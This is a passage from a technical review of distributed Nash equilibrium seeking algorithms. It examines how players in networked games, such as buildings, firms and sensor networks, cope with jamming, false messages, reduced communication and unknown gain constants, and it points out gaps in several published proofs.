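Feng, Ye and colleagues study this setting, with transmissions every Δ units of time. An attack of length τ can hit at most τ/Δ + 1 of them. Adding up over all attacks, the share of lost transmissions is at most 1/T_a + Δ/T_f in the long run. Players who freeze their actions and estimates whenever a message fails to arrive converge if

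1/T_a + Δ/T_f < 1.

No rule can do better, because at or above 1 an attacker within the limits can block every transmission. In a simulation of the electricity game, with the fixed part of the price at 10, the attacker struck 50 times and jammed the links for 1,465 of the 1,500 seconds. The buildings tried to transmit every 0.01 seconds, so they still had about 3,500 successful rounds and reached the equilibrium.

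Timing matters even more for players who learn their slope by experiment. In extremum seeking, a player varies its action in a regular wave, multiplies the cost it observes by the wave, and averages the result. Averaging over a full cycle cancels the constant part of the cost and leaves the slope. *Resilient Extremum Seeking Control for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Denial-of-Service Attacks* (2026) studies attacks that hit only the positive or only the negative half of the wave, and concludes that the amount of lost information does not by itself explain the harm. Suppose building 1 is at its equilibrium, where its cost is 82.9 and its slope is zero, and it varies its use by one unit either way. If an attacker deletes every measurement from the positive half and the building counts the missing values as zero, it computes a slope of about −53. The paper covers a single optimiser and leaves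 games to future work.

### The simulated attacks

Feng and Hu first ran ordinary augmented gradient play on the Cournot game. With a working two-way network, the six firms reached the equilibrium. When attacks cut various links, the firms' estimates neither agreed nor approached the equilibrium. The new rule converged under the same attacks. Since the two rules differ mainly in the gain κ and the balancing weights, the improvement probably comes from faster averaging while the network is intact.

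They repeated the comparison with the five buildings on a strongly connected digraph, which attacks reduced to one of three disconnected digraphs. With κ = 10, only the new rule converged. Convergence was faster with larger gains, more links and fewer players. Two of the gains they tried, 1 and 5, are too small for the theorem, which requires at least 5.8 in this game on any five-player network with unit links. Performance got worse when they violated both attack conditions, but the test raised attack frequency and duration together, so it cannot separate their effects.

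The last example has non-quadratic costs. The theorem doesn't cover it, because the slope of one player's cost grows exponentially and so has no Lipschitz constant. The printed costs also don't match the stated equilibrium, because player 4's slope, 1 + 2x_4, is zero at −0.5, not at the stated value of −2.

### What the players must know about the attack

Feng and Hu's rule requires every player to drop the gain κ as soon as any link fails, but the messages don't give every player enough information to do this. On the one-way ring, if the attacker jams the link from building 2 to building 3, only building 3 misses a message. The other four buildings have no immediate way to learn that a link has failed.

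The rule also uses attack flags. A player who stops hearing from a neighbour sends it a flag, and the neighbour then leaves that player out of its own averaging. This keeps a two-way link symmetric when one direction fails. But building 3 has no link back to building 2, so its flag would have to travel through buildings 4, 5 and 1. A one-way link has no opposite direction to switch off, so the flags could perhaps be dropped there, but players would still need to know about distant failures.

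An attacker can also interrupt the extra averaging that players use to learn the balancing weights. The gain κ still depends on the whole game and network, although each player tunes its own gains under jamming in *Fully distributed attack-resilient Nash equilibrium seeking for networked games* (Qian and Ding, 2023).

Feng and Hu assume that unspecified devices detect attacks. If messages are scheduled and arrive without delay, players do not need such devices, because a player who receives nothing at the appointed time knows that an attack is under way. Feng and colleagues use this method, and their players need no acknowledgements. But their proof assumes a two-way network on which every attack hits all links at once. If an attack hit only some links, some players would pause while others kept moving.

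Delays remove this easy test, because a missing message may only be late. *Robust Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Games Under Attacks and Communication Delays* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) considers attacks together with delays that vary over time. The players control their acceleration instead of setting their actions directly, and unknown disturbances act on them. The analysis has to include the recent past as well as the current state, since old messages are still arriving. If attacks are limited in how often they occur and in the share of time they take up, the players converge to the equilibrium from any starting point, though not necessarily at an exponential rate.

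### False messages

A false message, unlike a jammed one, arrives looking like any other and enters the average. The liar may also be one of the players. Suppose firm 1 convinces its five rivals that it makes 170 units. Each rival cuts its output by 10 units, and firm 1's best reply is to make 135, which raises its profit from 12,100 to 135² = 18,225. The rivals can tell something is wrong because they expect a price of 110 and sell at 145, but they can't tell from the price who lied.

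Gadjov and Pavel (2021), in *Resilient Nash Equilibrium Seeking in the Partial Information Setting*, argue that the problem has no solution in general unless players have some information that nobody can falsify. They therefore add an observation graph, which shows whose actions each player can see directly. A drone, for example, may measure the positions of nearby drones and rely on messages to learn the positions of the others.

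Let D be the largest number of liars that any truthful player hears. Each truthful player must hear at least 2D + 1 others, so that honest neighbours outnumber liars. The network must also be "(2D + 1)-information robust", which means that if a group contains player i and everyone who observes player i directly, but not the whole network, then someone outside the group must hear at least 2D + 1 of its members. News of player i's action can then spread from the observers to everyone, even if each player discards 2D messages. This condition requires at least 2D others to observe each action directly. To tolerate one liar, each player must hear at least three others, which rules out any ring.

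Players use the actions they observe directly and filter reports about the others. For each unseen action, a player discards up to D of the reports above its own estimate, starting with the highest, and up to D of those below, starting with the lowest. It averages the remaining reports with its own estimate and takes a gradient step. Suppose D = 1 and firm 3 believes that firm 1 makes 110 units. If it hears 108, 112 and 170, it drops 108 and 170 and averages 110 and 112. If the false report were 111 instead of 170, firm 3 would keep it, but 111 is between the honest values 108 and 112, so it has the same effect as a weighted average of them.

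With a small enough step, all players, including the liars, reach the exact equilibrium of the whole game. The proof assumes that the liars still update their own actions by gradient play, using only truthful information. Gadjov and Pavel argue that a selfish liar would want to do this. They also mention a saboteur whose own cost is always zero, but such a player violates their assumption that F is strongly monotone.

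For the five buildings with D = 1 and averaging weights of at least ¼, the theorem allows a step of at most about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. Gadjov and Pavel used a step of 1/40 in their example, in which 96 robots arrange themselves in formation and 12 of them add random noise to their messages. The noise averages zero, which makes it a milder form of lying than firm 1's.

Other methods don't need the observation graph but make different assumptions. *Attack-Resilient Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Networked Games Under Unbounded FDI Attacks* (2026) adds to each player's gradient play an identifier that estimates the injected false data while the game runs. The players converge to the equilibrium even if the false data are unknown and grow without limit. *Decentralized online stochastic generalized Nash Equilibrium seeking for multi-cluster games* (2025) lets honest agents proceed without knowing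 how many others are malicious, or which ones. Its guarantee is weaker, since it shows only that the honest agents' average regret and constraint violations per round go to zero in expectation.

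## Can the players send less without losing the equilibrium?

Faulty links or an attacker caused the silences discussed so far. Players may also choose to stay silent, because every transmission drains a battery and takes up part of a shared channel. A chosen silence does less harm than an imposed one of the same length if the players have agreed to report every change above a certain size, because a player who hears nothing then knows that its neighbours' values are still close to the last ones it received. This works only while the links are reliable, since a player who misses a message wrongly concludes that the sender's value has barely changed.

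### Messages only after a change

With event triggering, each player compares its current values with those it last sent and broadcasts again only when the difference is too large. Until then, its neighbours calculate with the old values.

The announcement threshold affects accuracy. Suppose that all players hear each other, and each announces its action whenever it differs from the last announcement by more than τ. The players can then stop adjusting their actions while all the announcements are slightly wrong, because no error is large enough to trigger a new announcement. A building may stop up to 0.17τ from its equilibrium use. A firm may stop up to 2.1τ from its equilibrium output, because firms react more strongly to each other.

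A threshold that shrinks to zero removes this error if it shrinks at the right speed. The time between two messages is roughly the threshold divided by the speed at which the player's values are changing, so a threshold that shrinks faster than that speed does makes messages more and more frequent, while one that shrinks more slowly holds back convergence. Ideally, the threshold would be a fixed fraction of the player's remaining distance to the equilibrium. A player that sends a message each time it has covered a tenth of that distance needs about 22 messages, evenly spaced, for each further decimal digit of accuracy. But no player knows this distance, so practical rules often use the player's disagreement with its neighbours instead.

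That disagreement can be zero for a moment while the player's own values are still changing. If the threshold depended only on the disagreement, the player would then have to send continuously. It might also show Zeno behaviour, sending infinitely many messages in a finite time, for example with gaps of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. No radio can do this, and the model breaks down at the time where the messages accumulate. Adding a small positive term to the threshold prevents this.

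### A trigger with a random element

Huo, Tsang and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Nash equilibrium seeking with stochastic event-triggered mechanism*, combine both kinds of allowance and add a random one. Their players use gradient play with leader-following estimates, and average only the values that they and their neighbours last broadcast. Writing x̂ and ŷ for those values, player i checks the following condition:

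```
drift        = (x̂_i − x_i)² + |ŷ_i − y_i|²
disagreement = |Σ_j a_ij (ŷ_i − ŷ_j)|²
send when      drift > σ_i · disagreement + (δ_i/c_i) · ln(κ/ξ_i)
```

Here σ_i and c_i are positive constants, and δ_i shrinks like e^(−ηt). The number ξ_i varies randomly between a small positive constant a and 1. Since κ is greater than 1, the last term is always positive.

The random number makes a player more likely to send as its drift grows. The simulation below uses c_i = 1, κ = 1.075 and a = 0.05. With these values and a uniformly distributed ξ_i, a player sends with probability 37 per cent if its drift exceeds the disagreement term by half of δ_i, 64 per cent if the excess equals δ_i, and 90 per cent if it is twice δ_i.

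According to their theorem, the players converge exponentially to the exact equilibrium on every strongly connected digraph, balanced or not, and each action can have its own constraints. F must be strongly monotone, the averaging fast enough and the action step small enough. The Lyapunov function adds a multiple of the sum of all δ_i to the usual action and estimation errors, so the trigger's allowance counts as one more error that shrinks by itself. The guaranteed rate for this function is at most η/2, so it is low when the allowance shrinks slowly.

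The printed proof omits the averaging gain from one term. With the gain restored, the proof no longer works for every σ_i up to the stated limit, only for those below some smaller limit.

The proof that excludes Zeno behaviour appears in the paper's preprint, Huo and colleagues (2023). It takes three steps:

1. Because the players converge, their values never change faster than some speed Z.
2. Up to any time T, the random term in the threshold stays above a positive amount proportional to e^(−ηT).
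3. A player's drift therefore needs a minimum time to reach the threshold, so it sends only finitely many messages before T.

This minimum time may be far too short to be useful in practice. With the simulation's settings and Z = 1, it is about 3 × 10⁻⁷⁵ at the end of the run. Huo and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds are too loose for comparing triggers, and they give no theoretical estimate of how often their players communicate.

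### Five sensor networks competing for spectrum

The evidence that players can send less comes from a simulation of five body sensor networks, which are groups of worn medical sensors that send readings to a health centre. Each network leases between 0 and 16 units of radio spectrum at a price that rises with total demand. At the equilibrium, the five networks lease about 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units. The game is as strongly coupled as the Cournot game, since a network's own action affects its slope only twice as much as any other network's action does.

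Huo and colleagues compared their trigger with two deterministic ones. The static trigger has a threshold that decays on a fixed schedule, and the dynamic trigger has a threshold that depends on an extra variable. The table gives the total broadcasts of all five networks over about 34 time units. Every reported gap is a multiple of 0.025, which was evidently the time step.

| | Static | Dynamic | Random |
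|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcasts | 1,864 | 903 | 332 |
| Share of possible broadcasts | 28% | 13% | 5% |
| Shortest gap | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.2 |
| Longest gap | 0.225 | 0.55 | 1.25 |

The random trigger also converged slightly faster than the other two.

Chance probably had little to do with this. The simulation used η = 10, so δ_i shrank by a factor of 22,000 per unit of time, while the squared errors in this game eventually shrink only like e^(−0.32t), even with perfect information. After one or two units of time, the random term was therefore negligible, and the players were following an almost deterministic rule based on disagreement.

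A likelier explanation is the large value of σ_i, which was 0.8 divided by the player's in-degree. On any strongly connected network of five players with unit weights, that value is at least four times the limit in the theorem. The simulation therefore shows that the trigger can work with σ_i above that limit, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

### Triggers that stop short of the equilibrium

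Some event-triggered methods only bring the players near the equilibrium. Huo and colleagues say this of the static law in their comparison and of an adaptive law for two-way networks. The method in *Intermittent Predefined-Time Nash Equilibrium Seeking via Event-Triggered Communication* also reaches only an approximate equilibrium, in exchange for meeting a predefined deadline. Its trigger excludes Zeno behaviour.

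*Robust Nash equilibrium seeking for multi-agent systems via event-triggered communication and control* (2026) keeps the exact equilibrium on directed graphs and applies the trigger to the control signals as well as the messages, so a machine adjusts its motors less often and they wear less. The players converge exponentially if there are no disturbances. With unknown disturbances, they still reach the equilibrium, but an exponential rate is not guaranteed.

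### Fewer bits in each message

A player can also shorten its messages. For example, it could send only the sign of each entry in its list and the size of the largest entry. With 32-bit numbers, a list of five would then take 37 bits instead of 160. But the receivers would decode the buildings' equilibrium, (3.94, 8.70, 13.46, 18.22, 22.99), as 22.99 for everyone, so the players could not stay at the equilibrium.

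*Linear Convergent Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking with Compression* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) solves this by having each player keep a reference list and send only the compressed difference between its current list and the reference. The player then moves the reference a fraction of the way along that compressed difference, and its neighbours make the matching update.

Suppose that a player's list stays at (21, 5, 1, 13, 16), its reference starts at zero and the fraction is one fifth. The first message decodes to 21 for every entry, so each entry of the reference moves to 4.2. The next difference is (16.8, 0.8, −3.2, 8.8, 11.8), which decodes to (16.8, 16.8, −16.8, 16.8, 16.8). The distance between list and reference falls from 29.9 to 22.6 after the first message, 17.0 after the second and 12.8 after the third. As the players settle, the differences and the compression errors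 shrink to zero.

When players average, they also use the decoded version of their own list. The error that a player passes to its neighbours therefore enters its own update with the opposite sign, which is known as error feedback. The compression can be very crude, since the theorem holds as long as the expected squared error is at most a constant times the squared size of the difference, and that constant may exceed one.

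Chen and colleagues state linear convergence for strongly connected digraphs with row weights. Their proof assumes that averaging never increases the ordinary squared error, but on unbalanced networks it can, as in the three-player example with errors of (3, 4, 3). Weighting the errors by ξ_i/ξ_j, as in the proof for uncompressed messages, repairs the argument if the steps are small enough.

In a test of the method, 50 sensors chose positions in a plane, so each list had 100 numbers. With each of three compressors, the sensors converged in about as many rounds as without compression. One of the compressors cut each message from 3,200 bits to 332.

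### Compression and triggering together

In *An Efficient Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking with Compressed and Event-triggered Communication*, Chen, Huo and colleagues (2023) let a player skip a message if its compressed difference is close to the last one it sent. The neighbours then apply the old difference again instead of assuming that nothing has changed. If the threshold for skipping shrinks to zero, the players reach the exact equilibrium, and if it shrinks geometrically, they converge linearly.

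A random version has no preset threshold and instead compares the change in the message with the distance between the player's list and its reference. In the 50-sensor game, it reached 1 per cent of the initial error with 1.24 per cent of the bits that an uncompressed deterministic trigger needed, and 1.42 per cent of the bits that Huo and colleagues' random trigger needed. Compression alone reduces the bits by a factor of about ten, so the remaining factor of seven or eight must come from sending less often or converging in fewer rounds.

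The proof leaves out the effect of skipped messages on the reference lists. This omission is harmless when the threshold shrinks to zero, but in the random version the omitted error is proportional to the distance that the references are supposed to close. Linear convergence is therefore certain only if the trigger is tight enough, with κ and the smallest value of the random number both close to 1.

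### Messages of a few bits

Sending one sign per entry still takes at least one bit for each entry in the list. *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking with Logarithmic Bit Rates over Digital Channels* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to about log₂(nd) bits plus a constant, for n players with d-dimensional actions. The players use augmented gradient play with reference lists, and each message describes a single number. In one version, this is the largest entry of the difference. In the other, it is a combination of entries that changes from round to round, which can be as simple as taking the entries in turn.

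The players divide each difference by a factor that shrinks on a schedule they all know, so messages don't need to include a 32-bit scale. The logarithm arises because correcting one of the nd entries may remove only 1/(nd) of the squared difference. The rounding must be fine enough not to undo that reduction, and each extra bit halves the rounding error.

Ren and colleagues call their result a lower bound, but the theorem shows only that this many bits are enough. In a simulation with 30 players and five-dimensional actions, two bits per message were sufficient, although the players needed more rounds:

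| Message | Bits per message | Rounds on a random network |
|---|---|---|
| Full list | 9,600 | 7,000 |
| One sign per entry | 150 | 14,000 |
| One entry in turn | 2 | 26,500 |

The paper gives a total of 530,000 bits for the last row, ten times what the row implies. Even the larger figure is less than 1 per cent of the 67 million bits for full lists. The theorem does not guarantee a saving in total bits, because its guaranteed rate can slow down in proportion to nd.

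The result covers only undirected connected networks because the proof uses the symmetric Laplacian to separate the average of the lists from their disagreement. On one-way networks, the 2022 method of Chen and colleagues comes fairly close. It lets a player send only the largest entry of its difference and that entry's position. For a list of 100 numbers, this takes 39 bits, 32 for the value and seven for the position.

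### Fewer things to estimate

All these methods shorten the messages, but the players still keep the same lists. With N players there are N lists of N numbers, so five buildings keep 25 numbers and a hundred keep 10,000, though many games can be solved with fewer.

In the electricity game, each building needs to know only the total. The comparison below shows how long the buildings take to come within 0.01 of the equilibrium on the one-way ring, with equal averaging weights and a step of 0.2. The figures for full lists are estimates from the slowest eigenvalue and assume that the buildings average their lists and then take a gradient step.

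| | Full lists | Average use only |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers per message | 5 | 1 |
| Numbers per round | 25 | 5 |
| Rounds | About 80 | 20 |
| Numbers in all | About 2,000 | 100 |

Shorter messages account for only a factor of five of the saving. The rest comes from speed, because with full lists the average copy of each action moves a fifth as fast as gradient play.

In *Distributed equilibrium seeking in aggregative games*, the aggregate need not be a plain sum. Each player may first apply its own function to its contribution, and the players track the average of the results. In the paper's example, electric-car owners choose two power levels for each period of the day and pay a fee that depends on the voltages across the grid. A player's message contains one number per grid connection point and period, regardless of the number of cars. With 100 cars, ten connection points and 24 periods,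 that is 240 numbers, compared with 4,800 for a full list of the cars' power levels. The aggregate would be longer than that list if there were more than two connection points per car.

Players can send less by sharing a total instead of full lists, but only the total requires balanced weights and can keep a permanent error after messages are lost.

In a graphical game, each player's cost depends on only a few other players. The 50-sensor game is an extreme case, because sensor i's cost is lower near sensor i + 1 and doesn't depend on the other sensors. If each sensor receives messages directly from that one neighbour, a message needs only two coordinates, or 64 bits uncompressed, compared with 332 bits for the compressed full list.

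How much communication a graphical game saves depends on whether the players hear directly from those who affect their costs. Suppose that sensor i needs the position of sensor i + 1, but the sensors form a one-way ring in which sensor i hears only sensor i − 1. The position of sensor i + 1 has to pass through all the other sensors before it reaches sensor i. Each of them must store and forward positions that have no effect on its own cost, and the messages are almost as long as full lists. If the ring runs the other way, no sensor has to relay anything.

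## Who can choose the step size if nobody knows the whole game?

Almost every guarantee so far requires a small enough step or a large enough gain, and the threshold depends on all the cost functions together, which the players are not supposed to know. Suppose the six firms can see everything and update with a step of 0.25. Each round multiplies an error shared by all the firms by 1 − 0.25 × 7 = −0.75, so they converge. If two more firms enter the market, l rises from 7 to 9 and the factor becomes −1.25. The error then grows by a quarter every round, even though none of the original six has changed its costs or its rule.

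Ye and Hu (2019), in *Adaptive Approaches for Fully Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Networked Games*, make the same criticism of their own earlier rule, whose gain may need retuning whenever a player joins or leaves. They call a method fully distributed only if its gains need no central information. Li and Tang (2025), in *Dynamic Nash Equilibrium Seeking for a Class of Nonlinear Uncertain Multi-agent Systems*, use the term more loosely. They apply it to a rule for two-way networks even though the rule's averaging gain must exceed (l²/m + l)/λ₂.

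### Who knows which constant

| Constant | What it depends on | Who could know it |
|---|---|---|
| l | Every cost function | Each player knows only how its own slope reacts |
| m | All cost functions together | Nobody, from its own cost alone |
| N | Who takes part | Anyone who keeps a full list |
| λ₂, or the size of P | Every link weight | Nobody directly, though N gives a bound in some networks |
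| Left eigenvector | Every link weight | Each player can learn its own entry |
| Decay and growth rates a and b | All of the above and the action gain | Only someone who knows the rest |
| Communication ratio | The equipment, or an attacker | Every player, afterwards, if all links drop together |

Players can sometimes work out a safe gain by exchanging a few numbers. In the electricity game, each building's row of the Jacobian has length 2.21. If every building keeps forwarding the largest value it has heard so far, all five know the maximum after four rounds, and l is at most √5 times that, or 4.94. If they also know that the Jacobian is symmetric, each can subtract the others' combined effect on its slope from its own effect, 2.2 − 0.4 = 1.8, and the smallest such value is a lower bound on m. A line has the smallest λ₂ of any connected two-way network with unit weights, so five players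 on such a network can use 0.38 as a lower bound on λ₂.

Together these bounds give a gain of 48, compared with 4.2 from the exact constants on the two-way ring. The larger gain is safe, but it slows the buildings somewhat if they communicate in rounds. The firms can't bound m this way, because their subtraction gives 2 − 5 = −3, which gives no useful bound on m. Even the buildings have to be told that the Jacobian is symmetric, because that is a property of the whole game.

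### Link weights that grow until the estimates agree

Ye and Hu's 2019 paper lets the players find the gain by trial. Player i gives each of its estimates a separate gain θ_ij:

```
c_ij      = Σ_k a_ik (y_ij − y_kj) + a_ij (y_ij − x_j)
dx_i/dt   = −∂J_i/∂x_i(y_i)
dy_ij/dt  = −θ_ij · c_ij
dθ_ij/dt  = γ_ij · c_ij²
```

The correction c_ij is the same as in their leader-following rule, and γ_ij is any positive constant. An estimate's gain rises while the estimate disagrees with what the player receives. If the gain is still too low for the game, the disagreement persists and the gain keeps rising.

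The proof adds a third part to the Lyapunov function, the sum of (θ_ij − θ*)²/γ_ij, where θ* is a large enough gain. No player needs to know θ*, because it appears only in the proof. While θ_ij is below θ*, averaging is too weak to guarantee that the other two parts fall, but as θ_ij rises, the third part falls by exactly the missing amount. The actions therefore reach the equilibrium, and every gain settles at a finite value.

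The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and the final gain may have little to do with what the game requires. For a single estimate of a fixed action, with error e and a correction equal to e, the quantity θ² + γe² stays constant, where θ is the gain. With γ = 1 and an initial gain of zero, an estimate that starts 16 units off ends with a gain of 16. If the buildings measured their use in watt-hours instead of kilowatt-hours, the gain would end at 16,000. Gains also never decrease, and measurement noise would keep raising them forever, which is why Cao and Yin let theirs decay.

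The proof needs symmetric links because, on a one-way network, the contribution of the growing gain no longer cancels the shortfall in the averaging. In a second version, Ye and Hu adapt a weight on each link instead, and both ends of the link must keep the same weight. This version also works when the network switches among connected two-way graphs, as long as it doesn't switch arbitrarily fast.

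Neither version covers periods without communication. The argument behind the threshold b/(a + b) needs V to shrink at a rate proportional to its size, but here V includes the gaps between the gains and θ*, which may not shrink. A high θ_ij doesn't protect the players during these periods either, because no messages arrive for it to act on.

### Steps that shrink

The second algorithm in *Nash equilibrium seeking under partial-decision information over directed communication networks* does not require the players to know m, l or any property of the network. They follow the rule that divides each step by ξ_i, but with a step size α_k that changes from round to round. The step sizes must never increase, and they must tend to zero but have an infinite sum. The step size therefore eventually falls below the unknown safe limit, and because the sum is infinite, the players can still move any distance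 after that. The theorem holds on every strongly connected digraph with row weights, but it gives no convergence rate.

Large early steps can increase the error. If the firms use steps of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, the first three rounds multiply a common error by 20, even with exact information, before later rounds remove it. Starting with smaller steps avoids this but can be very slow. With a step of c/k in round k, the slowest-shrinking error falls only like k^(−cm). For the firms, c = 1 gives the same slow rate as the gossip rule, and with c = 0.01, halving the error requires 2^100 times as many rounds. The players can be sure of converging without knowing m, but they need a rough idea of it to converge in a practical number of rounds.

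Bianchi and Grammatico found that steps of 1/(k + 1) worked better than the provably safe fixed step of 0.00003 in their market with 20 firms. This is expected because the first k shrinking steps add up to about ln k + 0.6, which exceeds the fixed steps' total of 0.00003k until roughly round 450,000.

Shrinking steps also make the players slow to react to change. If one firm's cost function changes after the firms have used steps of 1/k for 10,000 rounds, the slowest part of the resulting error takes another 10,000 rounds to halve. The players also have to agree on the schedule, as Ye and Hu point out about an earlier method with a decaying gain.

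Shrinking steps work well against silences, however. Players drift by the step size times the length of the silence, so silences of bounded length do less and less harm. None of the papers discussed here states a theorem for this case, but the earlier argument for small action gains carries over. On any strongly connected digraph whose links all drop together, each cycle multiplies a suitable combination of action and estimation errors by about 1 − cK, where K is the total step taken in that cycle and c is a positive constant. Since the steps add up to infinity, the errors go to zero. The same reasoning applies to He and Huang's slowed leader-following rule on jointly strongly connected digraphs, if the factor δ shrinks in this way.

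### Learning the eigenvector while playing

The rule above still divides by ξ_i, which no player knows at the start. Each player keeps a second list of N numbers, which starts with a 1 in the player's own place and zeros elsewhere. In each round, the player averages this list with its neighbours' lists, using the same weights as for the actions. After k rounds, player i holds row i of the matrix W^k, and every row of W^k converges to ξ.

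On the three-player network from the section on one-way links, where ξ = (2/9, 4/9, 1/3), the players' own entries are (0.5, 0.5, 0.33) after one round, (0.25, 0.42, 0.28) after two and (0.21, 0.43, 0.31) after three. Each player gives some weight to itself, so its own entry never reaches zero and the division is always possible. With a fixed step, Bianchi and Grammatico prove a linear rate as close as desired to the one for known ξ. But the bound on that step still depends on m, l and a measure of how fast the network averages. The extra lists also double the length of every message.

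If all links drop together, learning pauses, but if they fail separately, the players learn the wrong values. In the three-player ring where one link works at a time, in the order 1 → 2, 2 → 3, 3 → 1, the lists settle at (½, ¼, ¼), which is how much each player's number counted at the very start. The players' actual influence keeps rotating and is equal over a full cycle. Dividing by the learned entries therefore makes players 2 and 3 move twice as fast as player 1, creating an imbalance that wasn't there. Bianchi and Grammatico later proved convergence without the division, so players on a fixed network with small steps have little reason to learn ξ.

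### Gains that grow towards a deadline

Other designs fix the time of arrival in advance. *Prescribed-Time Fully Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Noncooperative Games* takes augmented gradient play and multiplies all the rates of change by

c + 1/(T − t),

where T is the deadline and c a positive constant. This works like a clock that runs faster and faster. By time t, the algorithm has gone through c·t + ln(T/(T − t)) units of its own time, and that total becomes infinite at T. Any rule that converges exponentially therefore arrives exactly at the deadline. The first version needs an averaging gain above (l²/m + l)/λ₂. A second version replaces that gain with link weights that grow as in Ye and Hu's method, so the players need no constants. Both require a connected two-way network.

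An exact arrival time is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. On the two-way ring, the slowest error in the electricity game decays like e^(−0.21t) under augmented gradient play. Under the prescribed-time rule with c = 0, it would decay like ((T − t)/T)^0.21, so 23 per cent of the error would remain with a thousandth of the time left. In the simulated electricity game, the prescribed-time rule took 1.2 seconds, compared with 13 and 21 seconds for two ordinary versions. But it used c = 20, and speeding up the ordinary versions by a constant factor of 20 would cut their times to 0.65 and 1.05 seconds.

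When links may fail, the accelerating clock is dangerous because it also speeds up the firms' drift. The firms can tolerate a silence of about 0.42 units of the algorithm's time before it leaves them worse off. This limits a silence to 35 per cent of the time left before the deadline when c = 0, and to about 0.02 seconds when c = 20. If the links are down at the deadline, the firms go all the way to their best replies. If they all had the same error when the silence began, they end up 2.5 times as far from the equilibrium as they were then.

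Feng and Hu also claim convergence on jointly connected networks that may be disconnected at every moment. Their condition contains the smallest λ₂ among the graphs, which is zero if any of them is disconnected, so no gain satisfies it. The claim itself can't hold in general. They assume a minimum time between switches, so the network stops changing shortly before T, and the last graph lasts infinitely long in the algorithm's own time. If that graph is disconnected, players in separate parts can no longer correct one another. The simulated players still converged, probably because c = 20 had already removed most of the error by then.

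*Prescribed-Time Distributed Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (Mudrik, Kaminer and colleagues, 2026) adds limits that the agents share, such as a total capacity. Each agent simultaneously estimates every other agent's state, adjusts its own action, and works with its neighbours to agree on a Lagrange multiplier for each shared limit, which must be the same for all agents at the equilibrium they seek. The gains for estimation and agreement grow faster than the gain for adjusting actions, so the errors from those two processes vanish by the deadline. The method needs a connected two-way network, and two gains must exceed thresholds that depend on the game and the network. The paper states only that large enough values exist.

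In a simulated market, 20 firms with a shared capacity limit and production quota communicated over a sparse, tree-shaped network. They came within about 10⁻¹¹ of the equilibrium at the 10-second deadline. The averaging gain would be infinite at the deadline, so the simulation caps it, but one second earlier it is already about 10,000. If the firms updated their estimates in simple steps, they would need at least 10,000 rounds of messages per second at that point, and a hundred times as many with a tenth of a second left.

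The method also gives up more privacy than its description as distributed suggests. Each agent moves its action so as to reduce the sum of everyone's squared slopes. In the electricity game, building 1 would move in proportion to

2.2·F_1 + 0.1·(F_2 + F_3 + F_4 + F_5),

and it can't compute the other four slopes without knowing how much electricity those buildings need. The messages carry actions and prices, but no slopes. So the agents either know all the cost functions already or have to exchange more than the paper describes.

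### Gains from measurements

When the players are machines, they may not even know how they themselves respond to a command. *Robust Data-Driven Nash Equilibrium Seeking under Partial-Decision Information* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces that knowledge with data. Before the game, each machine applies a varied input and records its response. It then solves a semidefinite program, a type of matrix optimisation that standard software handles, to find feedback gains that work for every model consistent with the noisy records. During the game, each machine averages its estimates with its neighbours' over a fixed two-way network and corrects for disturbances whose general form it knows in advance.

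The data replace knowledge of the machine's dynamics, but not of the other players' costs. The global constants are still needed, in the form of a bound on how strongly the other agents affect each one, and the agents have to exchange data to compute it. As printed, the theorem's condition on this bound can't be satisfied in any network of three or more agents, whatever the data. It requires each agent's own stability to be strictly greater than the combined influence of its neighbours. But an agent's estimates decay at a rate of δ times the number of its neighbours, where δ is the averaging gain, and the neighbours' estimates affect them with at least that much combined strength. The controllers may well work, but a proof would have to analyse the averaging across the whole network, using the Laplacian, instead of agent by agent.

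### When the game is less well behaved

None of these substitutes for the constants removes the need for strong monotonicity, which supplies the entry m in the two-by-two matrix inequality for the action and estimation errors. If F is merely monotone, that entry is zero, the determinant is −l², and no averaging gain makes the matrix positive definite. The adaptive proof would then need an infinite gain θ*.

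Gaps in communication make the problem worse. In the game with J_1 = x_1x_2 and J_2 = −x_1x_2, the players' actions circle the equilibrium. During a gap of length T, they move in a straight line instead, which multiplies their distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + k²T²). No amount of later communication brings them back.

Some methods work under weaker assumptions. Salehisadaghiani and Pavel's gossip rule needs only strict monotonicity, but they give no convergence rate. Bianchi and Grammatico leave strictly monotone games for future work. Li and Tang claim results for monotone games in their abstract, but their theorem assumes strong monotonicity. Wang and colleagues assume only that the equilibrium conditions have a unique solution, though their theorem has the difficulty described above. If the slopes are not globally Lipschitz, Ye and Hu say that their results still hold for starting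 points within any chosen distance, with a design that depends on that distance.

Limits on a single player's action are easier to handle. Projection never moves an action further from the equilibrium, even when distances are weighted by ξ, so Bianchi and Grammatico's theorems include such limits. The limits also cap how far a player can drift during a silence. But they break the adaptive proof, which uses F(x*) = 0 to bound the speed of the actions by their distance from the equilibrium, because a player held at its limit has a nonzero slope. Liu and Huang's projected rule comes to rest at such points, but its first step size must be below 2m/l², so choosing it again requires knowing the constants m and l.

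Shared limits are harder because the prices are new unknowns. Strong monotonicity pulls the actions towards the equilibrium, but not the prices. One-way links add another problem when each player adjusts its price according to its own share of the limit. Suppose buildings 1, 2 and 3 share a cable with a capacity of 27 units, communicate over the unbalanced three-player network, and each count 9 units as their share. The prices then settle when the ξ-weighted sum of the buildings' use equals the ξ-weighted sum of their shares, and the buildings use only 25.4 of the 27 units.

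### What is proved on which network

| Method | Constants still needed | One-way links | Links that come and go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing link weights (Ye and Hu) | None | No | Only switching among connected two-way graphs |
| Shrinking steps, learned eigenvector (Bianchi and Grammatico) | None | Yes | No |
| Fixed step, learned eigenvector (Bianchi and Grammatico) | m, l and the averaging speed | Yes | No |
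| Deadline with growing link weights (Feng and Hu) | None | No | Claimed, but the proof fails |
| Deadline with shared limits (Mudrik and colleagues) | Two gain thresholds, and all the costs | No | No |
| Gains from data (Wang and colleagues) | A bound on the coupling | No | No |

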